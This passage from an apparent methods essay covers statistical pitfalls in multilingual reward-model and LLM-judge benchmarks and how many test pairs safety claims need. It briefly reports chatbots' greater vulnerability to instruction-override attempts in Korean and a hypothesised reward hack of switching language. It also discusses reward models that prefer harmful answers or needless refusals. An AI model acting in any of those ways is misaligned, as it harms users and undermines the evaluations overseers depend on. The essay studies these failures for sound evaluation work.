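The table has one result for each training set, and the standard error covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items for these particular models. A claim about training languages in general also has to account for variation between training runs, which the published figures don't measure.

Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train a chatbot. They report an average increase in win rate of 9.5% across the four languages in one place, and increases of "up to 9.3% point" in another. An average can't be larger than the maximum, so either one of the figures is an error or the two are on different scales.

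### Scores of newer models

The best scores on M-RewardBench have risen by about seven points since the original table. The figures below come from Gureja and colleagues, Anugraha and colleagues, and *CroCo*.

| Model | M-RewardBench average | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (best in the 2024 table) | 83.5% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | – |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.0% | 76.3% |
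| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.8% | – |

The gains over GPT-4 Turbo are well beyond sampling error, but the differences among the new models often aren't. On M-RewardBench, mR3-Qwen3-14B leads GPT-OSS-120B by 0.13 points, and the standard error would be about 0.15 points even if results in different languages were independent. Its lead on MM-Eval is 1.0 points, or about two standard errors. That would be suggestive for a single planned comparison, but Anugraha and colleagues compare more than 20 models, which makes a chance lead of this size more likely.

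The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, for example, practically ties with GPT-OSS-120B on M-RewardBench but trails it by almost nine points on MM-Eval.

*CroCo* also reports scores in six European languages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge, leads the classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in all six, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and none of these leads is significant. Its average lead over all languages is 2.6 points, so its lead in the remaining languages must average about 3.4 points. Skywork averages 90.7% in the six European languages and about 87.3% in the others, while Qwen3.6 stays close to 91% in both groups. This resembles the older contrast between classifiers and judges, although two models are too few to establish a pattern. The scores in the six languages are also a poor guide to those in the rest. The appendix of *Mitigating Translationese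 Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) has more language-level scores on both benchmarks.

Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges in the seven languages of PRIMEAPE. They mainly report macro-F1, which measures how well a judge recovers each of the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) and weights them equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest average, 49.4, followed by GPT-5 with 46.8 and Qwen3-32B with 46.5. Gemini leads in six languages and Qwen3-32B in Urdu.

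The Urdu comparisons come from only 20 instructions, so Qwen3-32B's lead is weak evidence that it is the best judge in that language. Which judge ranks first also depends on how the prompt is worded. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three wordings, and the same judge came first with all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

Judges agree with people most in Hindi, where the median macro-F1 is 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages. This probably reflects how often the annotators declared ties more than how well the judges handle Hindi. On overall quality, annotators declared a tie in 2.0% of Hindi comparisons and 33.5% of Urdu ones, and judges choose ties much less often than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences between languages to language alone.

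The judges' preference for whichever answer comes first is stronger in some languages than in others. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is 0.20 to 0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and 0.07 to 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The 95% intervals of the two groups don't overlap, which is stronger evidence than most multilingual tables offer, although the intervals may be too narrow because there are so few instructions outside English.

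## Errors that more test items do not remove

The standard error of a benchmark score shrinks as items are added, because it measures only the variation due to which items were sampled. Wrong labels, faulty translations and items of unequal difficulty also shift scores. Adding more items of the same kind does not reduce these errors, so the confidence interval narrows around a wrong value.

### Wrong labels

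The label error rate e is the share of pairs whose recorded preferred answer is wrong in the language tested. On a correctly labeled pair, a reward model gets credit for being right. On a wrongly labeled pair, it gets credit for being wrong. If label errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, a model with true accuracy a has an observed accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If a fraction e of the labels in a language are flipped at random, a perfect model would score only 1 − e. This multiplies the gap between two models in that language by 1 − 2e but doesn't change their order.

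A wrong label also swaps the models' results on a pair, so if only A was right, only B gets credit. The pair is still discordant, so wrong labels shrink the lead without changing the discordance rate d. The number of pairs needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The table shows this for a true lead of 3 points and d = 0.2.

| Label error rate | Lead in the observed scores | Pairs needed for 80% power |
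|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 points | 1,740 |
| 2% | 2.9 points | 1,890 |
| 5% | 2.7 points | 2,150 |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 2,730 |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 4,850 |

More data can make up for random label errors when two models are compared in the same language, but not when one model's scores are compared across two languages, because each language has its own error rate.

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of three languages to choose the better answer in samples of M-RewardBench pairs, before and after filtering and refining the translations. The last column of the next table gives the calculated score of a reward model whose true accuracy is 85% in every language, assuming that the remaining disagreements are wrong labels.

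| Language | Agreement with labels, before | Agreement, after | Score of a model with 85% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% | 83.6% |

The model would appear to be 2.7 points worse in Hindi than in Spanish even though it is equally accurate in both. If the model got 12% of pairs right in only one of the two languages, the standard error of this gap on 2,869 pairs would be 0.65 points, so a paired test would almost always find it significant.

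The agreement figures rest on few items. Gureja and colleagues call each sample "stratified" but don't give its size. An appendix describes a check of 50 random items in Indonesian and Spanish. The Spanish figures fit a sample of 50, since 98.0% is 49 out of 50, but the 94.2% and 95.3% reported for other languages can't come from 50 items. If each language had the same number of items before and after refinement, the smallest samples that fit the printed percentages are 50 in Spanish, 69 in Hindi and 128 in Indonesian.

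With samples that small, the 95% interval for the label error rate is 2.3% to 14.0% in Hindi and 0.4% to 10.5% in Spanish. The two rates could be equal, so the 2.7-point gap illustrates the possible effect of label errors but is not a reliable correction to published scores. Uncertainty about the Hindi labels alone would add a standard error of about 2 points to the model's true accuracy, compared with 0.8 points from the choice of 2,869 pairs. Checking more labels would therefore help more than adding pairs. Measuring a 5% error rate to within 2 points takes about 460 checked labels, or about 1,800 to get within 1 point.

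These errors matter more as scores rise. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* reports 93.1% in Spanish and 90.8% in Hindi for its best judge, DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B. Correcting both scores with the estimated error rates gives 94.9% in Spanish and 96.2% in Hindi, which reverses their order. The error rates are too uncertain for the benchmark to show in which of the two languages this judge is more accurate.

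A label can be right even when a native speaker disagrees with it. Gureja and colleagues say most disagreements arose because an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. They discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the Safety section is meant to test. The low agreement figures before refinement therefore partly reflect misunderstood instructions, and the discussion may have raised the later figures. Some cases also have no obvious right answer. In one Indonesian example, an anxious user asks about valerian root and kava, and one answer explains how to prepare them while the other refuses. Which answer is better depends on the operator's policy, and people in different countries may disagree about the choice.

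### Labels inherited from English

Some labels were probably wrong before anyone translated the items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags 15 items in the Chat section of the English RewardBench, all from AlpacaEval, a collection of prompts with answers from many models. To label them, the builders of RewardBench took answers from two models with very different win rates and marked the stronger model's answer as chosen. People then checked the ranking, but without separate criteria for the content. In one flagged item, the user asks the model to play a climber on the summit of Everest, and the chosen answer begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions. In another, the rejected answer corrects a faulty transcription cleanly, while the longer chosen answer introduces new mistakes.

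*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 50 RewardBench items from those that its ten best models most often got wrong, and had three doctoral students judge each one. The students' majority verdict matched the benchmark's label on 98% of the items.

The two findings are compatible if reward models tend to agree with wrong labels. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM disagrees with only two of the 358 Chat labels. If all 15 flagged labels are wrong and belong to those 358 pairs, this model must agree with at least 13 of them. Checking only the items where models disagree with the labels would miss such errors, so testers should check a random sample instead.

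Shared mistakes also violate the formula's assumption. They raise a model's score and can put a model that favors long answers above a more accurate one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar problem in Chat-Hard, where some of the labels were determined by GPT-4 and so favor reward models trained on its preferences. These labels may also favor GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the two highest-scoring models in every language of the original M-RewardBench table.

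If an item's English label is wrong, its translations have the same wrong label. These errors affect the languages in similar ways, so they are a bigger problem for claims about a model's absolute accuracy than for comparisons between languages.

Few studies check their judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. In one paper, for example, the researchers built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had neither such a comparison nor a consistency check, and three of those eight used judges on text in low-resource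 languages.

### What translation does to a pair

A translation can make the rejected answer better than the chosen one, which is an ordinary label error, but it can also make the two equally good. In one English item, the user asks for help with the grammar of a sentence about a restaurant. Both answers remove the same comma, but only the chosen one explains why. That explanation may be wrong in a language with different comma rules, and the chosen answer may then be no better than the rejected one. Gureja and colleagues removed this item, along with tasks about software documentation and Excel functions that Google Translate handled badly, but problems they didn't notice may remain.

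If translation makes the two answers equally good in a share q of the pairs, a reward model can only guess on those pairs, and its observed accuracy is

(1 − q)a + q/2

This is the label error formula with e = q/2, so each such pair lowers measured accuracy half as much as a wrong label does. If 5% of pairs are like this, a model with 85% true accuracy scores 1.75 points lower. These pairs are also hard to find by asking annotators which answer they prefer, because an annotator who has to pick one of two equal answers will agree with the label half the time. Allowing ties, as PRIMEAPE does, would reveal more of them.

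Zhou and colleagues mistakenly describe M-RewardBench as professionally human-translated, which might lead readers to rule out translation faults as an explanation for differences between languages. Gureja and colleagues created it using Google Translate with human checks. They suggest that Google Translate comes close to human quality, but they didn't test whether human translations would change the scores or the ranking. The gap between GPT-4o's Chinese scores on two separate translations of RewardBench suggests that the choice of translation can affect scores far more than sampling error does.

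### Do judges prefer translated-sounding text?

Machine translation tends to produce grammatical but slightly unnatural text, often called translationese. *Mitigating Translationese Bias* argues that language models used as judges favor such text over human writing, especially in low-resource languages. If so, a judge's score for an answer would depend on how the benchmark's builders produced it as well as on its quality.

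The test works as follows:

1. Take a human-written or carefully translated reference answer.
2. Translate it into another language and back by machine, and keep the result only if its length is within 5% of the original.
3. In one version of the test, also add a small factual or logical error to the machine-made text.
4. Show the judge both texts in both orders, and discard cases where its choice changes with the order.
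5. Report the share of remaining cases in which it prefers the machine-made text.

The table shows average results for the untuned base judge when the machine-made text also contains an error.

| Source of the texts | High-resource languages | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya (answers to open-ended prompts) | 9.1% | 11.1% | 27.2% |
| Belebele (reading tests) | 8.1% | 9.1% | 12.6% |

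On the Aya texts, the judge chose the machine-made text over the human text 4.5% of the time in English and 47.2% of the time in Yoruba. These percentages don't show a preference for translated text, because all of them are below 50%. The machine-made text contains an error, so choosing it is a wrong verdict. A judge that couldn't read Yoruba at all would make that mistake about half the time, so poor reading could explain the whole result.

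Better evidence is that, in *Mitigating Translationese Bias*, the judge chose the machine-made text more often when that text was easier to predict from an English translation, or when the model's internal representation of it was closer to English. This supports the claim that such cues influence the verdict, but it is a correlation and doesn't show how much they affect a benchmark score.

In M-RewardBench, both answers are machine translations, so a reward model's bias toward translated text should mostly cancel out. But the scores still measure how well the model ranks translated answers, while users will usually want it to rank text written directly in their language.

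MM-Eval's Safety subset is more exposed to such errors because GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen refusals directly in each language, while Google Translate produced the rejected harmful answers. Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent and argue that this makes them an even clearer choice. But a reward model could score well by preferring fluent text, without recognizing harm. A model that prefers translated text will score badly for a reason unrelated to safety. Either effect could vary between languages, so part of the large losses in Basque and Swahili may have little to do with safety. A tester could check this by having the same system write both answers, or by translating both.

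### Different items in different languages

When each language has its own test items, the difference between a model's scores in two languages combines the effect of language on the model with the difference in difficulty between the items. Adding more items makes the estimate of this combined difference more precise but can't separate the two effects.

Test items drawn from the same source questions may still not be comparable across languages. MM-Eval's Reasoning subset starts from MGSM's 250 questions, which are the same in every language. Son and colleagues kept a question only if Qwen2.5-72B wrote both a correct and an incorrect solution to it, which left 115 questions in English and 222 in Telugu.

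The questions lost from the English test are probably mostly easy ones that Qwen solved every time. If so, the English test contains mostly harder questions, while the Telugu test still includes many easy ones. This would help explain why reward models score higher in low-resource languages on this subset. Son and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that wrong solutions in those languages are less convincing. A tester could compare the languages on the questions they share, but the solutions would still differ.

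Comparing two models' drops in score between languages is safer than looking at one model's drop, because both models face the same items. On MM-Eval Safety, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B drops 37.4 points from English to Swahili, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 drops 25.7. If the Swahili items were harder by the same amount for both models, the added difficulty would cancel out of the 11.7-point difference between the drops. But this difference combines the sampling errors of two comparisons. With a discordance rate of 0.3, its standard error is about 7.5 points, so it isn't significant. The method also fails if the added difficulty affects one model more than the other.

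Parallel items avoid most of these problems but introduce translation faults. Because parallel items and items written in the language have different weaknesses, a drop that appears on both is more convincing than a drop on either alone.

### Equal accuracy with unequal scores

A correct estimate of pairwise accuracy can also miss an error that matters in use. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that score levels shift between languages. They had four prompted judges and four classifiers score the rejected answer from each pair in 23 languages, with about 100 items per language in each of the four sections.

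The prompted judges' average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The classifiers' average scores, adjusted for the models' different scales, were lowest in English and highest in Greek. The classifiers tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81).

One Safety item, about why free speech leads to hate speech, shows how such a shift can leave pairwise accuracy unchanged. Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranks the answer that challenges the premise above the rejected one in both English and Ukrainian. But it scores the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a single cut-off between those scores would block the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

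For each model and section, Zhou and colleagues set a threshold at the median score and counted how many of each language's answers scored above it. The gap between the highest and lowest language averaged 33.4 points for the classifiers and reached 43 points in Chat-Hard. Some of this gap is due to chance, because it compares the highest and lowest of 23 small samples. If scores are roughly normal and as correlated across languages as Zhou and colleagues report, sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 12 points, far less than they found.

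Subtracting each language's average offset reduced the mean gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points, without changing any pairwise accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in the spread of scores and to items that models score differently depending on the language. But by a similar calculation, samples of this size would leave a gap of about 10 points even if the correction worked perfectly, so their data can't show how much of a problem remains.

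The paper overstates how stable pairwise accuracy is. It describes accuracy as above 90% and nearly constant across languages, but in its table the eight evaluators average between 80.0% and 90.9%. In Chat, Skywork-LLaMA-8B falls from 99% in English to 74% in Hebrew, and URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B falls from 97% to 56%. Accuracy therefore identifies some weak languages, but it would not have identified Ukrainian as one, because Skywork-LLaMA-8B scores 91% there in Chat and 87% in Safety.

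Zhou and colleagues' claim that evaluators are more generous in low-resource languages also applies only to the rejected answers they tested. Son and colleagues scored both good and bad answers in 122 languages and found that in low-resource languages, bad answers got higher scores and good answers got lower ones. For example, the judge Prometheus2-8x7B gave a well-made reading test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, and gave an incoherent test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic. If scores move toward the middle, subtracting one offset per language can't fully correct them, and a filter that uses them would accept more bad answers and reject more good ones.

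The cause is unclear. Zhou and colleagues found that scores were higher in languages whose text was less predictable to the underlying model. But within a single language, less predictable answers often got lower scores in the two chat sections. A text's language also helped to predict its score even after they accounted for predictability.

The top reward model in an accuracy ranking may therefore be a poor choice for a filter. The table compares the four classifiers on accuracy and on how much their scores depend on language. The F statistic divides the variation between languages by the variation within them, so a higher value means a stronger dependence on language.

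| Classifier | Mean pairwise accuracy, Chat and Safety | F statistic for language |
|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 90.9% | 8.4 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 88.5% | 29.1 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.3 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 83.0% | 4.1 |

The least accurate classifier has the most consistent scores across languages, and the second most accurate has by far the least consistent scores. Four models are too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and consistency, but they are enough to show that ranking models by one doesn't reliably rank them by the other.

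An offset that is the same for every answer in a language does no harm when choosing the best of several answers in that language, because only their order matters. It does directly affect a single cut-off used for all languages. It could also affect training that compares rewards across languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a language model might learn to earn higher rewards by switching language, but they did not test this.

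### Does a higher rank mean a more useful reward model?

Even a benchmark with perfect labels and translations may rank reward models differently from how well they perform the task they will be used for. The AlpacaEval pairs in RewardBench compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. Choosing the best of 32 answers from one language model differs because the answers are more alike and a single bad answer with an inflated score is enough to make the reward model choose wrongly.

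Son and colleagues ran a best-of-32 test of five reward models on competition mathematics. The models' results correlated strongly with their rankings on MM-Eval (R² = 0.848, p = 0.0265) but hardly at all with their rankings on M-RewardBench and RewardBench.

With five models, however, the 95% interval for the MM-Eval correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. For a benchmark with a measured correlation of zero, it runs from −0.88 to 0.88. These intervals overlap so much that the experiment doesn't establish that MM-Eval predicts better than M-RewardBench. With five models, a true correlation of 0.7 would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 14 reward models, and detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29, no matter how many preference pairs the benchmark contains.

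How well a benchmark predicts results also depends on the task. About 40% of MM-Eval's core pairs are mathematics, which gave it an advantage in predicting results on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues' comparison used cultural tasks, so neither study shows how well the benchmarks predict the quality of ordinary conversation in a given language.

Gureja and colleagues leave open whether reward models with higher M-RewardBench scores produce better language models after training. They cite an English study by Ivison and colleagues (2024), in which reward models with better RewardBench scores did not necessarily do so. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), RewardBench 2 scores are more closely related to results in both training and best-of-n selection than scores on earlier benchmarks are. But RewardBench 2 is in English, and the relation may be weaker in other languages.

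Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad answers, which can matter in training. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on English dialogues after randomly swapping some preference labels. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average margin between chosen and rejected answers for one model, and swapping about 33% halved it for another. Pairwise accuracy didn't follow the same pattern, so two reward models with similar accuracy can give training signals of different strength.

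A developer choosing a reward model for Turkish can use benchmark accuracy to rule out weak candidates. To choose among the rest, the developer can use each one to select answers or train a model on Turkish prompts from the intended use, then have Turkish speakers compare the resulting answers without knowing which reward model was used.

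## Choosing benchmark sizes for safety claims in low-resource languages

Current benchmarks have the least safety data in low-resource languages. Gureja and colleagues label 16 of the 22 languages in M-RewardBench as high-resource and the other six as mid-resource. Son and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up no more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. MM-Eval includes four such languages. Its Safety subset has 93 pairs in Swahili, 93 in Basque, 89 in Galician and none in Telugu, so the two benchmarks have 275 safety pairs in low-resource languages between them. PRIMEAPE adds 200 comparisons in Yoruba, but its annotators judged nearly all safety comparisons to be ties.

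Larger collections of safety prompts exist in other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, with translations that professionals proofread twice. None of the ten languages is low-resource, and a tester would still have to add a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

### Official safety tests

Governments have tested AI systems in some low-resource languages through the international network of AI safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts three published joint exercises by the network. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports the second, which tested the answers of two chatbots in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations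 Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third, which gave tasks to AI agents in nine languages. Both exercises show how much data an official test collects per language, though neither tested reward models. The table adds calculated intervals for a score of 85%.

| Test | Items per language | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second exercise, full set | 699 | ±2.6 points |
| Second exercise, Farsi | 248 | ±4.4 |
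| Second exercise, Cantonese | 148 | ±5.8 |
| Second exercise, one category such as violent crime | 100 | ±7.0 |
| Third exercise, all tasks | 158 | ±5.6 |
| Third exercise, fraud or data leakage alone | 79 | ±7.9 |

Vij and colleagues base their headline results on a single run per language and give no confidence intervals. They report that every language stays within about 10 to 15 points of English, and the full sets are large enough to check this. Some smaller comparisons mean very little. On one dataset, a chatbot gave acceptable answers to 44 of 48 Japanese prompts (91.7%) and 43 of 48 English ones (89.6%), a difference of one prompt. The Japanese team says that firmer conclusions would need more prompts.

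Two of the language reports give counts that allow a paired analysis. In Korean, 98 attempts to override the chatbots' instructions succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. If these counts cover both chatbots and all 251 prompts, the Korean success rate is 13.7 percentage points higher than the English rate, with a 95% interval of 9.5 to 18.0. Even if the two chatbots always failed on the same prompts, the interval would be 7.7 to 19.7, so the chatbots are more vulnerable in Korean than in English.

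In Farsi, 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable when the English answer was acceptable, and six were unacceptable in both languages. The report doesn't give the number that were unacceptable only in English, but even if it was zero, the measured loss would be only 4.2 percentage points. But one evaluator judged all the Farsi answers, and the prompts left out attempts to override instructions, the category in which the chatbots were weakest.

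A safety result applies to one version of a model, so someone must be able to repeat the test when the model changes. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya, the network's only African member, annotated answers in the second exercise and designed tasks for the third, but they found no record of Kenya running the models. It is unclear whether Kenya's institute could repeat the Swahili tests without help.

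### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Small tests often show no significant loss of accuracy relative to English even when the loss is real. Suppose a reward model is truly 5 points less accurate in Swahili than in English, and its discordance rate d between the two languages is 0.2. The difference would not be significant in 91% of tests with 30 parallel pairs, 81% with 91 pairs and 14% with 736 pairs. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a developer could improve its chance of passing by collecting less data.

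On MM-Eval's Safety pairs, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scores less than a point lower in Galician than in English. But the 95% interval for the difference, calculated with the unpaired formula, runs from 11 points higher in Galician to 13 points lower, so the model could still be much worse in Galician.

To support a safety claim, the tester therefore has to assume that the model is unsafe and accept it only if the data contradict this assumption. Three common versions of such a claim need very different amounts of data.

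### No worse than English by more than a margin

For a non-inferiority test, the tester first fixes a margin M, the largest loss from English that is still acceptable. The model passes if the upper end of the interval for its loss is below M:

D + 1.645 √((d − D²)/n) < M

Here D is the measured drop from English on n parallel pairs. The factor is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a loss matters, so the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. For 80% power, the number of pairs needed is

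n = (1.645 + 0.842)² d/(M − δ)² = 6.18 d/(M − δ)²

where δ is the true drop.

| Margin | True drop | Pairs, d = 0.1 | Pairs, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 250 | 495 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 690 | 1,370 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 2 points | 0 | 1,550 | 3,090 |

The 495-pair figure applies only if the model is as accurate in the new language as in English. That assumption is optimistic, since the ten best models in the original M-RewardBench table lost an average of 6.0 points in Safety. A model with a true loss of 6 points should fail a test with a 5-point margin, and collecting more pairs makes failure more likely. If GPT-4 Turbo's true loss was the 3.2 points measured, showing that it was within 5 points of English would take about 3,900 pairs.

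If there is no true drop and d = 0.2, M-RewardBench's 736 Safety pairs give 80% power to rule out a drop of 4.1 points or more. At the same power, the 93 Swahili pairs in MM-Eval could rule out only a drop of 11.5 points or more, even if every pair had an English counterpart.

Expressing the margin as a change in errors helps show how loose it can be. If a model is 97% accurate in English, a 5-point margin allows the error rate to rise from 3% to almost 8% in another language.

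Non-inferiority to English also doesn't show that a model is safe if the English result is poor. On MM-Eval, GPT-4o chose the safe answer in 41.3% of English pairs and 42.7% of Galician ones. With enough data, it might well pass a non-inferiority test in Galician, although guessing would have scored higher in both languages. A non-inferiority claim should therefore include an absolute limit on errors.

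### An upper limit on the error rate

If a model makes no errors on n pairs, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is the rate at which a perfect result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero errors on the 93 Swahili pairs would show that the error rate is below 3.2%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 pairs without an error.

To have an 80% chance of making no errors on 299 pairs, a model needs a true error rate of 0.07%, about one thirteenth of the 1% limit. Allowing some errors requires more pairs but gives models that are under the limit a better chance of passing. The next table shows exact designs for a limit of 5%.

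| Errors allowed | Pairs needed | True error rate with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 208 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 336 | 2.4% |

The tester must choose the number of allowed errors in advance. If a tester plans to allow zero errors in 59 pairs, sees one, and then extends the test to 93 pairs, the model gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of wrongly passing it rises above 5%.

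A zero-error design would have been unrealistic for MM-Eval. In the published results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the most accurate of the twelve models on Safety overall, made 32 errors on the 93 Swahili pairs.

The limit applies to prompts like those in the test. People who want harmful answers will search for prompts that make the model fail, and their success rate can be much higher than the limit.

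### Safe in every language

A developer may want to claim that a model is safe in all 22 languages of a benchmark. If the model must pass in every language to support the claim, each test can use the 5% level without correction, but a good model is more likely to fail at least one test by chance. For an 80% chance of passing all 22 independent tests, each needs a power of 0.8^(1/22), or 99%. This raises the 0.842 in the formula to 2.32 and the number of pairs by a factor of 2.5. With d = 0.2 and no true drop, a 5-point margin requires about 1,260 pairs per language and a 2-point margin about 7,870.

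Parallel items reduce this somewhat, because all the tests use the same English results and so tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between the measured losses is 0.5, the factor is about 2.2 and the 5-point margin requires about 1,070 pairs.

M-RewardBench is too small for this claim. Suppose a model is exactly as accurate in each of the 22 languages as in English, again with d = 0.2. With 736 Safety pairs per language, it would meet a 5-point margin in a given language 92% of the time, but it would meet the margin in all 22 only about 15% of the time if the tests were independent.

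The weakest language largely determines whether a model passes in every language. With 1,260 pairs per language, a true loss of 2 points in one language lowers the chance of passing in all of them from 80% to about 62%. It makes sense to collect extra pairs for the languages where a pilot suggests a loss, which will often be the low-resource ones.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A reward model can err on safety in two ways, by preferring a harmful answer to a refusal or by preferring a refusal when the request is harmless. In one Indonesian pair from M-RewardBench, the user asks for the best way to crush an opponent at chess. The chosen answer gives advice on strategy, and the rejected one refuses to help hurt anyone, "physically or metaphorically".

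Lambert and colleagues' English RewardBench has 740 Safety pairs in five subsets.

| Subset | Pairs | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Refusal |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Helpful answer |

In total, the refusal is better in 490 pairs and the helpful answer in 250. M-RewardBench has four fewer Safety pairs. A model could score about 90% on the English set by ranking the harmful answer higher in 15% of the 490 pairs and making no errors on the rest. Another could get about the same score by ranking the refusal higher in 30% of the 250 harmless cases and making no errors on the 490. The first model would be dangerous as a filter, and the second would train chatbots to refuse ordinary questions.

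A model that always preferred refusals would score 66% on these pairs. It would score 100% on MM-Eval's Safety subset, where the chosen answer is always a refusal. A high score there therefore doesn't show whether a model avoids needless refusals in Swahili or Basque. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which translates prompts that test for both needless refusals and failures to refuse, notes that the earlier multilingual safety sets it reviews don't cover the two together.

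Reporting the two error rates separately leaves fewer pairs for each. With d = 0.2 and no true drop, 490 pairs support a non-inferiority margin of 5.0 points, while 250 pairs support a margin of 7.0 points. Needless refusals may also be harder to test in translation. A harmless prompt that sounds dangerous often depends on an English word with two meanings, and the translation may lose the dangerous meaning.

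### A plan with 500 pairs

Suppose an operator wants to use a reward model in Swahili and can pay for 500 pairs. A reasonable plan is as follows:

1. Use 300 pairs with a harmful request and 200 with a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Adapt them from English pairs, and use each prompt only once so that the results are independent.
2. Have two Swahili speakers choose the better answer in every pair without seeing the English label or each other's choice. A third speaker settles disagreements.
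3. Before running the model, set the maximum error rates. In this example they are 10% for harmful answers and 15% for needless refusals.
4. Run the model on all pairs in both languages and count the two kinds of error separately.

The model passes if it makes at most 21 errors on the 300 harmful requests and at most 21 on the 200 harmless ones, by the exact binomial calculation. A model with a true error rate of 6% on harmful requests has about an 80% chance of passing that part, while one with a rate of 7% has a 56% chance. A model that has a true rate of needless refusals of 9% has about an 80% chance of passing the harmless part. A model with true error rates of 6% on harmful requests and 9% on harmless ones would pass both parts about 65% of the time, so an operator who expects these rates should collect more pairs.

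The plan can show that a model is clearly below these limits, but it can't support much finer claims:

- **A very low error rate.** Even with no errors on the 300 harmful requests, the upper limit would be 1%.
- **Safety on one topic.** If 30 of the requests concern self-harm and the model gets all of them right, its error rate on that topic could still be as high as 9.5%.
- **A small loss from English.** With d = 0.2, the 300 harmful requests support a margin of 6.4 points. All 500 pairs together would support 5 points, but that would mix the two kinds of error.
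- **A choice between similar models.** Even with d = 0.1, two models must differ by about 5 points on the harmful requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Label errors can greatly reduce a model's chance of passing. If 2% of the labels on harmful requests are wrong, and those errors are independent of the model's, a model with a true error rate of 6% will appear to have an error rate of 7.8%. Its chance of passing falls from 80% to 36%, or to 3% if 5% of the labels are wrong.

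If the model shares the mistakes in the labels, it will look safer than it is. Its true error rate could then exceed the measured one by as much as the label error rate. A further speaker should therefore relabel a random sample of the finished pairs. The operator could report invented results like these:

> In 300 Swahili pairs with a harmful request, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher 14 times (4.7%, 95% upper limit 7.2%). In 200 pairs with a harmless request, it scored the refusal higher 17 times (8.5%, upper limit 12.5%). Before the test, we had set maximum error rates of 10% for harmful requests and 15% for harmless ones. The model made 9 errors on the English versions of the 300 harmful requests, so its error rate was 1.7 points higher in Swahili (upper limit 3.9). A fourth Swahili speaker relabeled 150 randomly chosen pairs with harmful requests and changed no labels.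 We adapted all prompts from English and did not test prompts written by Swahili speakers.

The limit of 3.9 points assumes that the model failed on nine pairs in Swahili alone and four in English alone. With so few discordant pairs, the normal approximation gives 3.6, which is slightly too low, so the example uses Tango's score interval, which works better with small counts.

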